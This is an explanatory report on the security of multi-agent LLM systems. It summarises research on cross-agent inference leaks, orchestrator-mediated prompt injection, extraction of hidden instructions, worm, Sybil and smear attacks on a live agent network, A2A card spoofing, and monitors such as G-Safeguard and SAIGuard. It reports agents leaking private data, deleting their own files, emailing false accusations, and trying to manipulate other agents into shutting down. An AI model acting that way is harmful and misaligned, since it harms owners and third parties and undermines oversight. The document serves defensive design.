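- From the reviewer, he learns that the agency charges its workers' pay plus 25%. The reviewer has to be able to explain why it approved an invoice.

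Lind therefore earned €6,000 ÷ 1.25 = €4,800 in May. The employee needed the first answer to know whose pay he had calculated. Without the third, he would know only that Lind earned less than €6,000.

A rule that examines each answer separately can't prevent this, because it has to treat the same answer the same way every time. The €6,000 figure is safe to give to a manager who receives nothing else, but not to someone who already has the other two facts. The rule must release it to both or withhold it from both. No single answer is the sensitive one either, since whichever of the three comes last completes the calculation.

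*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested defences in 119 scenarios. Each agent held a different table, and a questioner had to combine answers from several agents to work out either a private fact or a harmless one. The questioner received a correct plan of what to ask, so the results show how much a well-prepared attacker could learn but are little evidence of how often attackers would find the right questions. In the results table, "private" is the share of private facts the questioner failed to work out, and "harmless" is the share of harmless ones it got right.

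| What the agents did before answering | Qwen3-32B: private | Qwen3-32B: harmless | Gemini 2.5 Pro: private | Gemini 2.5 Pro: harmless | GPT-5: private | GPT-5: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned step by step | 31.1% | 68.9% | 34.1% | 65.9% | 70.5% | 63.6% |
| Also considered sensitive combinations and past questions | 29.8% | 64.4% | 39.1% | 73.9% | 92.1% | 64.0% |
| Also estimated what the questioner knew and wanted | 88.8% | 57.1% | 96.6% | 52.9% | 94.2% | 61.6% |
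| One agent voted several times, and any vote could block | 97.1% | 57.4% | 92.7% | 61.0% | 81.1% | 65.6% |
| All agents shared their histories and voted, and any agent could block | 86.5% | 70.2% | 89.9% | 69.7% | 88.0% | 66.3% |

For two of the models, the first row probably shows no protection at all. With Qwen3-32B, the questioner failed on 31.1% of the private facts and the same share of the harmless ones. Gemini's two figures also match. In both cases, the questioner seems to have failed through its own mistakes.

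Patil and colleagues favour the joint vote because it protects most private facts without increasing the number of harmless questions blocked. With Qwen and Gemini, however, a single agent that voted repeatedly protected more, so the main benefit of sharing histories was fewer unnecessary refusals. A stricter measure requires the agents to protect the private fact and also allow the matching harmless one. Even the best performer, the joint vote with Gemini, did both in only 61.8% of cases.

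The joint vote also has the drawback that the agents read each other's questions and answers, so each one ends up with all the pieces of information. An attacker who hijacked any one of them could work out Lind's pay without asking another question.

### A protected database that leaks through an orchestrator

Databases usually check whether the person asking may read a record. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gets around this check without breaking it. The target system had an orchestrator and two other agents, one that queried a staff database and one that sent email. The database had a public table and a private one with social security numbers, and the database agent could open the private table only for users with permission. The attacker had no permission but could put text in a field of the public table.

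The attack begins when an authorized user asks something harmless, such as which department a colleague works in. The database agent reads the planted text, also fetches the social security numbers, and returns them with a request to email them. The orchestrator then passes that request to the email agent. Every query runs with an authorized user's permissions, so the database allows it.

An attempt counted as successful only if the right numbers reached the attacker's address. When the attacker did not know how the database was organised, the attack worked about once in 7 to 9 requests with GPT-4.1-mini, depending on the size of the database. The rate was one in 14 to 20 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and one in 34 to 56 for GPT-4.1. The attack never worked with o4-mini or Claude Sonnet 4. Naik and colleagues point out that even at one success in 500 requests, a company whose 100 employees each make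 one request a day would lose the data in about five days.

A test of the orchestrator's contribution removed the email agent and changed the attacker's goal to copying the private data into the public table. With GPT-4.1, a database agent did this once in 167 to 250 requests when working alone, and once in 42 to 63 under an orchestrator. Claude Sonnet 4 never did it alone but occasionally did under an orchestrator, though apparently only once with each of the two larger databases. With Gemini, the orchestrator made the attack slightly less likely to succeed. The orchestrator therefore amplifies the threat for some models but not for others.

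A strong orchestrator didn't make up for weak specialists. When Claude Sonnet 4 directed agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, the attack worked once in 6 to 16 requests. The weaker model had reworded the planted request, and nothing the orchestrator received looked suspicious.

Two controls from earlier in the design would stop this route even if no one recognises the attack. Answering a question about someone's department requires only the public table, so access limited to what that request needs would exclude the private table. The email tool could also reject any address not on a fixed list.

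### The system's own secrets

A system's hidden instructions, tools and topology are also worth protecting, because a competitor could copy them and an attacker could use them to decide which agent to target. In *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much an outsider can recover by sending requests and reading only the final answers. They used a method called MASLeak to attack 810 generated applications, each with three to six agents.

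With GPT-4o, they recovered 72% of the agents' role descriptions and 80% of their task instructions word for word. With GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 57% and 64%. They almost always found the right number of agents, and their reconstructions of the topology scored 0.87 to 0.90 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Tools were harder to identify, with averages of 35% to 71% depending on the model. Results were similar for 20 applications built with CrewAI or on Coze, a platform that hosts agents. The abstract gives a success rate of 87% for instructions, which appears to be GPT-4o's average score for similarity of meaning.

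Defences designed for single agents helped only a little. Warnings in the instructions, reminders after the user's text and markers around that text each reduced exact recovery of role descriptions from 62% to between 46% and 48%. One detector missed 72% of the attacks and another missed 82%.

Telling agents to keep their instructions secret is not enough either. In *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave every specialist agent an explicit rule to refuse requests for its instructions. They then trained a model to write attacks through trial and error on a practice system. It succeeded in 62% to 89% of attempts on instructions it had not seen before, depending on the kind of specialist, while three older automated methods never exceeded 28%. Against four other models, its average success rate was 48% to 64%. All the target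 models were small, and the tests used only two sets of hidden instructions for each kind of specialist, so these rates may not hold for the large models that many companies use.

Designers should still assume that outsiders will eventually read an agent's instructions, and keep passwords and bank details out of them. The rules in them should also keep working once people know them. For example, if the reviewer's instructions let invoices below €500 through without a matching order, a fraudster who reads those instructions can send invoices for €490. If software instead picks some small invoices at random for a full check, knowing about the check doesn't help the fraudster avoid it.

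### Choosing what each agent receives

The simplest protection is to give each agent only what its task requires. The payments agent needs the supplier, the amount and the approval, but not the list of what the company bought. The orchestrator can pass along an invoice number without holding the invoice's contents, and software can then supply each agent with the fields its role permits.

The reviewer still needs the whole invoice, but the company can limit the reviewer's output, for example to "approve", "reject" or "ask a person", plus a reason from a fixed list. Even short answers can together reveal private information if someone else chooses the questions. A supplier that could ask whether a rival's price is above a given amount could find any price up to €1,000,000, to the nearest euro, with 20 questions, because each answer halves the range and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

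Sharing less makes cooperation harder. The filter on internal messages that El Yagoubi and colleagues tested lowered task success from 78.6% to 73.9%. In another 50 tasks, where agents could share no sensitive data, success fell to between 35% and 65%. In *CalBench*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that arranged meetings without access to each other's calendars. An assistant that withheld information to protect its owner's privacy could leave the others unable to divide the inconvenience fairly. A test that counted only completed meetings would miss this. Assistants could perhaps rate each time slot from 1 to 5 without giving reasons, although enough ratings would still reveal a pattern.

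**Recipient and purpose labels** state who may receive a piece of data and what they may use it for. Unlike provenance labels, they restrict where data can go. When an agent combines several pieces, software should limit the result to recipients allowed by every piece's label. Suppose a supplier's account number may go to the records and payments agents, and its prices may go to the reviewer and the payments agent. A summary that uses both may go only to the payments agent. A monthly report that draws on hundreds of records may have no permitted recipients, in which case a person will have to approve its release.

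Labels on particular words or numbers are lost when an agent paraphrases them. El Yagoubi and colleagues sorted 226 leaks by type and found that about 82% were reworded, for example by saying that a patient was being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnosis code. Software can instead label everything an agent writes after it has read private data, but, as with hostile content, harmless messages then get labelled too. A system called Maris checks messages and tool calls against a declared policy, but Yang and colleagues point out that it works only if those messages and calls pass through it.

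An agent can leak information through its actions alone. If it has read about a supplier's money troubles, it might start rejecting that supplier's invoices more often, and others could guess why. Yang and colleagues also found that researchers have paid little attention to whether limits on who may receive information and how it may be used still hold after the information is summarised. A company can test whether they do by planting an invented fact in a restricted record, letting the agents work for a while and searching their later output for the fact in any wording.

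Labels would not have protected Lind's pay, because the employee was allowed to receive each of the three answers and so would also be allowed to receive the combination. To stop him, software has to track what each recipient has already received. It could keep a list, which the agents cannot access, of the kinds of information about each order that have gone to each person or agent, without storing the values. A rule could then prevent anyone outside the personnel department from receiving all three of the worker's name, the payment and the agency's fee for the same order. The third request would go to a person for approval.

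This covers only the combinations that someone thought to list. It also fails if two colleagues split the questions between them, if the agency publishes its fee, or if the recipient lies about who they are, for instance by posing as an auditor.

When agents must never pool what they know, it is safer to keep their data separate from the start. For example, a company taking bids from two rival suppliers can run a separate copy of its email agent for each supplier, with its own memory and access to only that supplier's records. A copy that has never read the rival's price cannot disclose it, even if it obeys instructions planted in the text it reads. The company should have a different agent compare the bids, and that agent should not be able to write to either supplier or to any memory the two copies read, because a single shared summary would give each copy access to the rival's price.

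## Connecting agents that have different owners

The company can keep two suppliers' data apart because it runs both copies of its email agent. Suppose the furniture supplier now uses its own agent to submit invoices, answer the reviewer's questions and ask when the money will arrive. The company does not control that agent and cannot read its logs. Provenance labels, shrinking scopes and call budgets still work inside the company, but the supplier's software can ignore them. The company also has to decide whether to let the agent in, how to recognise it next time and how to end its access.

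*Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes seven problems that agents from different organisations create or make much worse. Three concern data, and four concern behaviour: agents form groups whose members nobody has vetted, they may collude, their owners' goals may conflict, and agents that keep adjusting themselves may drift. Goals can conflict even without an attacker. For example, the supplier's agent may press for early payment while the company's agents try to pay late, each doing its job. Ko and colleagues fear that developers will connect agents first and secure them later, as happened with the early internet.

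### Microsoft's attacks on a live network

In April 2026, Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* described attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each working for a human owner. The agents ran on models from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 class, and a timer activated them every few minutes. They could post in a public forum, send private messages, schedule meetings, trade goods and pay each other. They also voted on each other's posts, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools. By the time of the tests, the agents had weeks of past conversations and established reputations.

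One attack was a worm that began with a single private message presented as a game. The message told the agent to send the attacker private data from its owner's wallet and then forward the message to another agent. All six agents in the test group complied, each choosing the next victim itself. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The attack used over 100 model calls, which the victims' owners paid for.

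In another attack, the attacker got one agent to post a false claim that a second agent was behaving suspiciously, then prompted a few others to upvote it and comment. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The reaction was less spontaneous than that total suggests, because the agent that made the claim wrote 108 of the comments and the attacker had prompted some of the other commenters. Some commenters invented supporting evidence, and an agent that called the thread a witch hunt got more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted anything, so its reputation was never at risk.

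The attacker also tried a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as several. It registered three agents with official-sounding names, which took only the standard registration. Each wrote to the same victim about an invented audit and named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it. Many agents complied. One listed five agents it had exchanged private messages with, summarised each conversation and gave the times and number of messages. All three auditors had written to it within eight seconds, which might have made a person suspicious. Another agent added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. Some refused, and one objected that "a chorus is not a credential". The victims had looked for confirmation, but only from the attacker's own agents.

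In the last attack, one agent held details of its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact. The attacker told a second agent to help the first one settle in and report back, and never contacted the first agent. The second agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire, which contained no trace of the attacker. Over five messages, it obtained all four kinds of information and passed them on.

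A few agents became more careful without specific instructions. One began posting warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. This is encouraging, but Microsoft Research gives no figures for the improvement. The manifesto spread through the same forum and votes as the smear, so an attacker could promote a harmful norm the same way.

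Microsoft Research says that these attacks can't be reproduced by testing agents in isolation, but it reports no matching tests on single agents. The claim is probably too strong for two of the attacks. A tester could send a lone agent three scripted messages from false auditors, send another copy only one, and compare how often each complies to measure the effect of apparent agreement. A tester could also ask a lone agent directly for the wallet data. If it complied as often as the agents in the network did, the disclosure would be an inherited threat and only the forwarding would depend on the network. The smear more plausibly needs a network, because the agents' own comments became evidence for other agents.

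The worm result is also uncertain because only six agents were tested. Even if each agent had only a 61% chance of complying, independently of the others, all six would comply in about one run in 20. Each agent forwarded the message to one other, so the worm could keep moving but could not multiply. The study doesn't break down the results by model, and all of the models are now old. It shows that these attacks can work on agents with real histories, but not how often they would work today.

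Microsoft Research recommends limiting how far and how fast messages can travel, quarantining suspected worms, checking that seemingly independent agents are independent, and recording which agent told another what. It also recommends training models to treat other agents' messages as untrusted and giving people a reliable way to intervene. These measures are sensible, but its further suggestion that agents require a stated reason before acting would not have stopped the go-between, because the attacker supplied a plausible reason. The records would also be harder to assemble on an open network than on Microsoft's platform, which it ran entirely, because an investigator would need every owner along the route to hand over its logs.

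### What agents did with real email accounts and files

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and lasting memory, with no restrictions on their tools. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents talked to their owners and each other on the chat service Discord, and 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail.

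One researcher, who owned none of the agents, persuaded an agent called Ash to co-write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved in its memory a link to the document, which the researcher could still edit. The researcher then added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways. After a reminder to check the constitution, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and it shared the link with another agent. Ash's owner had written none of these rules. Blocking the researcher's account would not have ended the researcher's influence, because Ash could still have read the document.

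Another researcher took the display name of Ash's owner. In a channel where Ash had already dealt with this researcher, Ash noticed that the account still had the same permanent ID and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the name, deleted its own memory and instruction files, and reassigned administrator access. In a later test, an impersonator got Ash to email its whole contact list an invented accusation against a named person. Shapira and colleagues suggest including the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions. Having software check the ID before any privileged action would be safer.

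A researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, and they were still doing so at least nine days later. They had used about 60,000 tokens (pieces of text a model processes), a small amount for that long, but one of them had also set up a background job to check for new messages indefinitely.

The agents also resisted some attacks and helped each other. One refused to publish a fake system announcement meant to make readers send out their identifiers and spread a false alarm. Another taught a fellow agent how to download research papers, and when the first method failed on that agent's machine, the two worked out why.

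Shapira and colleagues tested whether such failures could happen and did not measure how often they do. People started most of the agents' actions. This study also had no single-agent comparison, and much of the damage could have happened with one agent. For example, an impersonator can get a lone agent to delete its files. However, the attempts to shut down other agents and the sharing of the constitution required a network.

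A researcher sent the agent Ash a made-up password and then asked it to delete the email. The incident accidentally reached a public network when Ash described it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that gained 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks. Someone else's agent then put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing the password and deleting it without permission. Microsoft Research also mentions an early network for agents that filled up with spam and scams soon after its launch. These incidents show that false accusations and fraud occur outside laboratories, but they are anecdotes and don't show how common serious harm is.

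### How agents find each other under Agent2Agent

Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 as an open standard that lets agents from different makers work together. It reached version 1.0 in 2026 and is now under the Linux Foundation, according to Tyk's *A2A security*. Under A2A, the company's agent would deal with the supplier's agent as follows:

1. The supplier publishes an agent card, which gives its agent's name, web address and skills.
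2. The company's agent finds the card, usually in a registry, and decides whether the agent suits the task.
3. It connects using ordinary web security and submits a task. The task has its own number and a status such as "working", "input required" or "completed".
4. The supplier's agent returns the result as an artifact, such as a document.

The company sees the card and the results but not the instructions, memory or tools behind them. According to *A2ABreak* (2026), the standard recommends or permits most of its important security controls but does not require them. The only mechanism for verifying an agent's identity when it is discovered is optional.

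*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six attacks on a system built from the A2A project's official samples, with versions for travel, healthcare and finance. A host agent passed users' requests to three remote agents, and all four ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last column of the table shows the results after the researchers added NeMo Guardrails, a filter from NVIDIA. Ranges cover the three versions.

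| Attack | How it works | Success rate | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card spoofing | A fake card imitates a genuine one | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | An agent does things its card does not list | 100% | Not tested |
| Half-open tasks | Many tasks wait for input that never arrives | 100% | 85–91% |
| Endless cycle | Agents keep revising their work in response to each other | 100% | 66–73% |
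| Request forgery | A link makes a remote agent fetch data from its own internal network | 100% | 23–48% |
| Script injection | A returned document contains code meant for the user's browser | 100% | 91–94% |

These rates depend on what counted as success. Half-open tasks and cycles succeeded if they denied service, for example by causing a timeout. Request forgery succeeded if a marker from the internal network came back. Script injection succeeded once a document with a marker reached the client agent, whether or not any code ran in a browser. The 100% rate therefore shows that the system did not remove the code, but not that the code would have done harm. The filter stood between the user and the system, so its results are weak evidence of what a filter on the links between agents could do.

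For card spoofing, the researchers showed a model one genuine card among several fakes and asked it to pick one. In the main test, five models chose a fake about 82% of the time on average. With ten fakes and one genuine card, picking blindly would give 91%. In a separate test, they varied the number of fakes:

| Fake cards alongside the genuine one | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose a fake | 76% | 87% | 95% |
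| Expected from a blind choice | 75% | 83% | 88% |

The models did about as badly as chance because the cards contained little evidence of which were genuine. A careful reader could have spotted some fakes, such as those with a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. Others differed from the original only by a slightly higher version number, and nobody could identify those without knowing the original. The cards also had no field for a signature. The test is therefore better evidence that no model can reliably authenticate a card by reading it than that these models have poor judgement.

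The system's failure to detect capability cloaking is harder to excuse. The cloaked agent had instructions to invent its answers and label them as fabricated, yet by the researchers' measure the system never noticed the problem. Performance on harmless tasks fell by 20% to 32%.

Several of these attacks are old ones in a new setting. Li and colleagues compare half-open tasks to a flood of unfinished network connections, and request forgery and script injection to well-known attacks on websites. The usual remedies still apply, so software can limit how many unfinished tasks each owner may have, stop cycles, refuse links to internal addresses and strip active code from documents. The researchers also advise telling the host agent to protect its neighbours as well as itself, since the host passes the harmful link or document along.

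### What a valid signature leaves unproved

A signed card would defeat most spoofing if the company already knows the supplier's key. The signature proves that someone with that key approved the card and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the key belongs to the supplier, which someone has to check separately. It also doesn't prove that the agent has only the skills on its card, or that the supplier hasn't replaced the software behind it. As with messages inside the company, a message the agent signs may still be false.

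An agent can do harm even while following the protocol. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) notes that all 11 weaknesses in *A2ABreak* comply with the A2A specification. It also cites work in which an outside agent got an internal tool to perform sensitive operations solely through the meaning of its request, without breaking the protocol or gaining extra permissions. For example, the supplier's agent might ask the records agent what the company pays a rival for similar chairs, supposedly to correct a pricing error. The supplier's agent is genuine, its signature is valid and the request is in the right format. The company has to refuse because of who would receive the information, so this decision falls under the rules on recipients.

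One system may also grant too much access to an identity that is valid in another. An attacker who gains access through A2A may reach tools through the Model Context Protocol if the two systems are built on different assumptions about whom to trust. The company's tools should therefore check the supplier's permissions again, even when the request comes from one of the company's own agents.

### NIST's work on agent identity

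In February 2026, NIST asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how organisations should identify agents, what information an identity needs to include, and how to issue and revoke keys. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for Galluzzo's conference talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The project focuses on agents that an organisation knows. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project does not aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may.

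In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* warned against five habits:

- Giving an agent a person's password.
- Using keys that stay valid for a long time.
- Granting broader access than the agent needs.
- Running an agent under a user's local account.
- Asking people for so many approvals that they stop reading them.

NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system operating it. Existing standards support the narrow, short-lived tokens that such agents need. NIST is right to start with these measures because a company can adopt them now, but they mostly help with agents whose identities the company manages itself.

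According to the post, the problem is harder when customers bring their own agents. A business has little control over such an agent's identity, and may be unable to tell the agent from the customer if the customer has shared a password with it. Likewise, if a sales clerk at the supplier gives an agent her login, the company's logs will show her name for everything the agent does. The company should therefore offer suppliers a separate agent login that is easier to use than a shared password.

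The design tenets by Booth and three colleagues followed in October. A common system is still some way off, even within one government. In August, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, had said the government had no unified way to identify agents across its agencies. Companies that want to connect their agents now will have to agree on most of the details with each other.

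### Admitting a supplier's agent

The company should decide the following before the supplier's agent sends its first message.

| Item | What the company should require | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verified owner | A legal entity, confirmed through contact details the company already has, and a key tied to it | Someone steals the key or hijacks the agent |
| Cost of new identities | A signed contract for each owner, with one set of limits for all of that owner's agents | Two real companies collude |
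| Starting limits | Permission only to submit invoices for existing orders and ask about their status | The agent behaves well until its limits rise |
| Checks outside the network | Confirmation of account numbers by phone, and of deliveries from the warehouse's own records | Someone deceives the employee who checks |
| Liability | A contract that covers losses, log retention and the deadline for reporting a hijacked agent | The supplier cannot pay |
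| Revocation | A way to cut off the agent at once without the supplier's help | The supplier keeps what its agent has learned |

Charging for registration would be a weak defence against false identities. If three fake auditors could help steal €8,400, the fee would have to exceed €2,800 per identity to make the fraud unprofitable. Honest small suppliers would not pay that much. Requiring a contract with a verified owner would add little cost for honest suppliers, who need a contract anyway. If all of an owner's agents share the same limits and count as one party, the owner gains nothing by creating more.

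Recommendations from other agents should not raise the limits. In Microsoft's network, the attacker used another agent's reputation instead of earning its own. Paid invoices for goods that arrived are better evidence, since a fraudster would have to deliver real goods to produce them. But they don't show whether someone has since hijacked the agent, so the company should confirm any new bank account by phone, however long it has traded with the supplier.

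The supplier's messages should reach the company's agents as data in fixed fields, never as rules. If the two companies need shared rules, for example for handling a disputed invoice, people from both should agree on a fixed version. The company's agents should load their own stored copy instead of following a link. A stored copy would have stopped the researcher from adding holidays to Ash's constitution after Ash had accepted it. If the agreed rules conflict with the company's own, the company's software should apply the stricter limit.

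Shapira and colleagues leave open whether responsibility for a leak lies with the person who asked for the data or with whoever deployed an agent without enough safeguards. The company and the supplier can settle part of this in their contract. For example, the contract could make the supplier bear any loss caused by messages signed with its key until it reports the key stolen, which gives the supplier a reason to report theft quickly. Such a clause does not bind outsiders, so an employee whose private data leaked could still have a claim against either company.

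A supplier's agent should lose access when the contract ends, when the supplier reports a theft or when the agent breaks its limits. Removing the agent's card from a registry only stops new agents from finding it. The company also has to reject its key, cancel its tokens, close tasks that are waiting for its input and stop any background job that contacts it. The company must also prevent the supplier from registering the agent again under a new name, which is another reason to tie limits and bans to the verified owner. The contract can require the supplier to delete the data its agent has collected, but the company usually can't check that it did.

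## Monitoring, containing and repairing a compromised system

Some attacks will get past the limits on roles, permissions and messages, so the company also needs to detect an attack, stop it and undo its effects. The tools for this do very different jobs, and Yang and colleagues compare them on five questions: which attack path a defence blocks, what it can observe, where and when it can intervene, what it has to trust, and what the company can still recover if the defence fails.

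Suppose the company is considering two defences for the invoice system. A message filter would check each message to the records agent and block any that looks like a planted instruction. A system-wide monitor would collect all five agents' messages, tool calls and register changes, and could hold a payment.

| Question | Message filter | System-wide monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Which path does it block? | A planted request on its way to the records agent | A payment that depends on an unconfirmed change of account |
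| What can it observe? | The wording of one message at a time | Messages, tool calls and register changes, linked by invoice number |
| Where and when can it intervene? | Before the records agent reads the message | Before the payment tool runs |
| What does it have to trust? | That every request passes through it and that hostile text looks hostile | That the logs are complete and no agent can edit them |
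| What can the company recover if it fails? | Nothing, unless the filter keeps a record of what it let through | A list of affected entries and payments, but not the money |

The filter acts earlier than the monitor, but it does not stop the attack if the false account number can also reach the register as a routine update. The monitor covers both routes, but it must be able to hold the payment. If it only writes a log that someone reads the next morning, the loss will already have happened.

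### Watching one agent, one link or the whole system

A monitor on one agent can keep a detailed history of what that agent normally does. On the records agent, it might show that account changes have doubled in a week, but not that one of them was prompted by a stranger's PDF. A monitor on one link can compare each message with its task and stop the message before delivery, but it misses anything that travels by another route.

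A monitor that covers the whole message graph can connect the mail reader's report with the orchestrator's task. Yang and colleagues point out that it may have to work from coarser logs than a local monitor and requires more trust in whoever runs it.

Even the complete message graph omits the register, through which the false account reaches the reviewer. The monitor therefore also needs a record of who read and wrote each register entry, kept for as long as the entry can affect payments.

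### G-Safeguard cuts off suspected agents

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, built a detector that works on the message graph. It runs after each round of conversation:

1. Software collects what every agent wrote and who received it.
2. A text model converts this into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. Each agent becomes a point in a graph, and the messages between two agents become a link.
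3. A graph neural network updates each agent's numbers using those of the agents that wrote to it. The result reflects what the agent received as well as what it wrote.
4. A classifier turns the result into a probability that the agent is compromised.
5. The software cuts the outgoing links of suspected agents before the next round, so they can no longer influence anyone.

G-Safeguard trains its detector on labelled attacks against small groups of agents running GPT-4o-mini, then tests it on other models, topologies and group sizes. It defines attack success rate as the share of agents that misbehave or answer wrongly, so the rate measures how far an attack spreads. In a group of 65 agents, the rate after three rounds was 50.8% without G-Safeguard and 11.5% with it.

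The detector's effect depended on the model. In attacks through tools in a star topology, it reduced the share of misbehaving agents from 40.2% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini but raised it from 16.7% to 25.0% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude's share also rose under tool attacks in the other three topologies. The detector, which had learned from GPT-4o-mini's conversations, may have cut off some of the Claude agents that were resisting. A company should therefore test such a detector on its own agents and repeat the test when it changes a model.

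Wang and colleagues acknowledge that G-Safeguard can act only after some agents are already compromised. That delay may be acceptable when agents are discussing an answer, but in the invoice system the money could be gone by the end of the first round.

### SAIGuard checks messages before delivery

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, try to predict what a message would do before anyone reads it. In a pilot with six agents, a tool attack changed no single agent's measured state by more than 3%, but it changed the combined state of the group by 51.8%. That gap depends heavily on how they combined the states, so it is a reason to watch the whole system rather than a measure of harm. Their detector works as follows:

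1. Software holds a new message and converts it into numbers, along with each agent's role, memory, tools and history.
2. A graph neural network estimates how the message would affect the recipient and then the agents connected to it. Each layer of the network stands for one round of conversation, and the tests used two layers. The agents themselves do not run during this step.
3. A second network, which has learned only from clean runs, tries to reconstruct the predicted state of each agent and of the whole group. It makes larger errors on patterns it has not met before.
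4. If any error is above its threshold, the software intervenes. It blocks a hostile message from outside. If someone has altered a message between two agents, it discards the message and asks the sender to write it again.

The threshold is

*τ* = *m* + *k* × 1.4826 × MAD,

where *m* is the median error in clean runs, MAD is the median distance of those errors from *m*, and *k* sets the sensitivity. The researchers used *k* = 3. If the errors followed a normal distribution, this would put the threshold about three standard deviations above the average.

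The table shows attack success rates averaged over four topologies, mostly for groups of eight agents running GPT-4o-mini, with three attacks in each group.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 19.3% | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| Tool attack | 54.1% | 18.1% | 9.6% |
| Poisoned memory | 51.2% | 39.7% | 3.4% |
| Messages altered on the way | 14.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
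| **Average** | 34.6% | 17.4% | 5.4% |

Most of SAIGuard's advantage over G-Safeguard comes from memory-poisoning attacks. Against prompt injection, it did better by less than a percentage point on average and did worse in the star topology. Groups of agents also answered more accurately with SAIGuard, averaging 89.8% correct, compared with 79.5% with G-Safeguard and 63.8% with neither. These figures come from groups under attack, so they do not show how much SAIGuard would disrupt normal operation.

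Asking the sender to rewrite a message works only if the sender is honest. A mail reader that has accepted a planted note will probably repeat the request. SAIGuard would probably also miss the fraudster's account number, because a report with a false number looks almost the same as one with a genuine number.

### What false alarms and central logs cost

In one test with poisoned memory, SAIGuard caught 99.0% of the hostile messages, and 98.4% of the messages it flagged were hostile. But attacks were common in that test. Suppose a detector catches 99% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and ten of the company's 100,000 messages a month are hostile. Each month, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and ten genuine ones. At five minutes each, the false alarms would take an employee more than 80 hours.

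The false alarm rate also depends on the number of agents, because SAIGuard flags a message if the error for any agent is too large. With eight agents, each message goes through nine checks, one for each agent and one for the whole group. If errors on harmless messages were independent and normally distributed, about 1.2% of those messages would fail at least one check. With 80 agents, about 10% would. Real errors will not fit these assumptions exactly, but a threshold that suits a small group may be too strict for a large one. Raising *k* reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. In tests by Shi and colleagues, detection was most stable with *k* between 2 and 4.

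A better way to reduce the work is to check fewer messages. If only 200 messages a month could lead to a change of account, a 1% error rate would produce two false alarms, and the company could have a person look into both. For other messages, the system could just log the alarm.

Responding to an alarm also disrupts legitimate work. Cutting off the orchestrator in a star topology stops all the work, and instructions that make agents more suspicious can also make them refuse harmless requests, as happened in the simulated chemistry laboratory. Holding one payment while a person checks it is much less disruptive.

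Logs detailed enough to reconstruct the fraud would also contain every supplier's prices and the temporary bookkeeper's pay. The employee who had to question three agents to work out what Maria Lind earned could find it in the logs with one search. The company can reduce this risk by keeping two logs. The monitor would use the first, which lists who sent a message to whom, which records changed, and when. The second would hold the full text in an encrypted store that two people have to open together. The drawback is that the monitor could no longer check the wording of past messages.

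Deleting logs early protects privacy but makes investigations harder. In Chu's hypothetical refund case, six weeks passed between the planting of the text and the fraud, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days could not have found the source.

If the monitor is a language model, the hostile text it reads could mislead it. It should therefore be able to return only a fixed verdict, such as "allow" or "hold", for ordinary software to act on. An attacker who took control of such a monitor could still delay payments or let a bad one through, but could not send money.

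### Four defences in one system

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested a combination of four defences on a six-agent system that analyses financial filings:

- Every message between agents carries a signature and a record of its origin, and agents quarantine unsigned messages.
- A sanitiser at each agent's boundary checks the format and length of what goes in and out, and a small classifier looks for instructions hidden in data.
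- Software outside the models limits each agent to the tools its role requires.
- An anomaly detector compares the traffic with a map of expected messages.

They tried 14 kinds of attack with 50 attack texts each, or 700 attempts per model, on three models that are now old: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. An attempt succeeded if an agent acted outside its permitted scope, and they reported the highest rate among the three models. They reported that overall success fell from 31.2% with written instructions alone to 4.2% with all four defences. The last column of the table is an average calculated from their results for each group of attacks, weighted by the number of attacks in the group.

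| Defence | User's input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signed messages with provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Boundary sanitising | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Role-scoped tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
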